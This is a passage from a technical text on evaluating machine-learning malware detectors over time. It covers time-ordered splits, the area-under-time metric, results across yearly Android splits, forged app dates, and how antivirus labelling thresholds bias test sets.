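3. The test set must contain about as large a share of malware as the detector would encounter in use.

Breaking the second rule lets a detector learn to tell old apps from new ones. Synthetic examples can cause the same problem. If a generator rebuilds malware from 2020 with a compiler from 2026, its output contains traces of the newer compiler that the benign files from 2020 lack.

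The third rule matters because F1 depends on the share of malware in the test set. One of the detectors, trained on a set with 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.45 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.94 on one with 90%. Recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on that share.

The tuning data should come after the training data and before the test data. Pendlebury and colleagues take it from the end of the training period. For example, an engineer might train on data from January to August, tune on September and October, and test on data from November onwards.

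To summarise how a detector ages, they calculate its area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1+f_N}{2} + \sum_{k=2}^{N-1} f_k\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is the detector's score in test period $k$, and $N$ is the number of periods. The first and last periods count half as much as the others. If monthly scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the AUT is $(0.65+0.7+0.6)/3 = 0.65$. To measure the effect of augmentation, engineers can use recall at a fixed false positive rate as the score and calculate it separately for plain and disguised malware. If the two are combined, a change in how often attackers use disguises could look like a change in the detector.

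In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with 259,230 Android apps over five years. They also added Windows programs and PDF files, on which detectors' performance declined less over time. Chow and colleagues later showed that one time-ordered split isn't enough by training detectors on each year of the same Android collection and testing them on the next year. The table gives the AUT of the F1 score.

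| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

A researcher who used only the last split would have ranked MalScan first, though it did worst on the other three. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits, plus the individual results if the detectors' scores are close.

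Dates can also be wrong. The date stored in an Android app is easy to forge, and since 2016 the standard development tools have removed it by default. Chow and colleagues advise using the date an app appeared on its market. For detectors built on pretrained language models, Evertz and colleagues recommend test data from after the model's training cutoff. But public data hasn't necessarily leaked into a model's training data. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 developer notes from a well-known vulnerability dataset, and none of the models could complete any of them.

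New, well-disguised malware is particularly hard to label reliably. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Researchers also often count a file as malicious only if several antivirus engines flag it, and leave out files flagged by fewer. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt one Android dataset with a minimum of two engines instead of 15, a detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77, because the stricter rule had favoured malware that was easy to detect. In a test of obfuscated malware, that rule would tend to discard the best-disguised samples, so engineers need to manually check some of the files that only a few engines flag.
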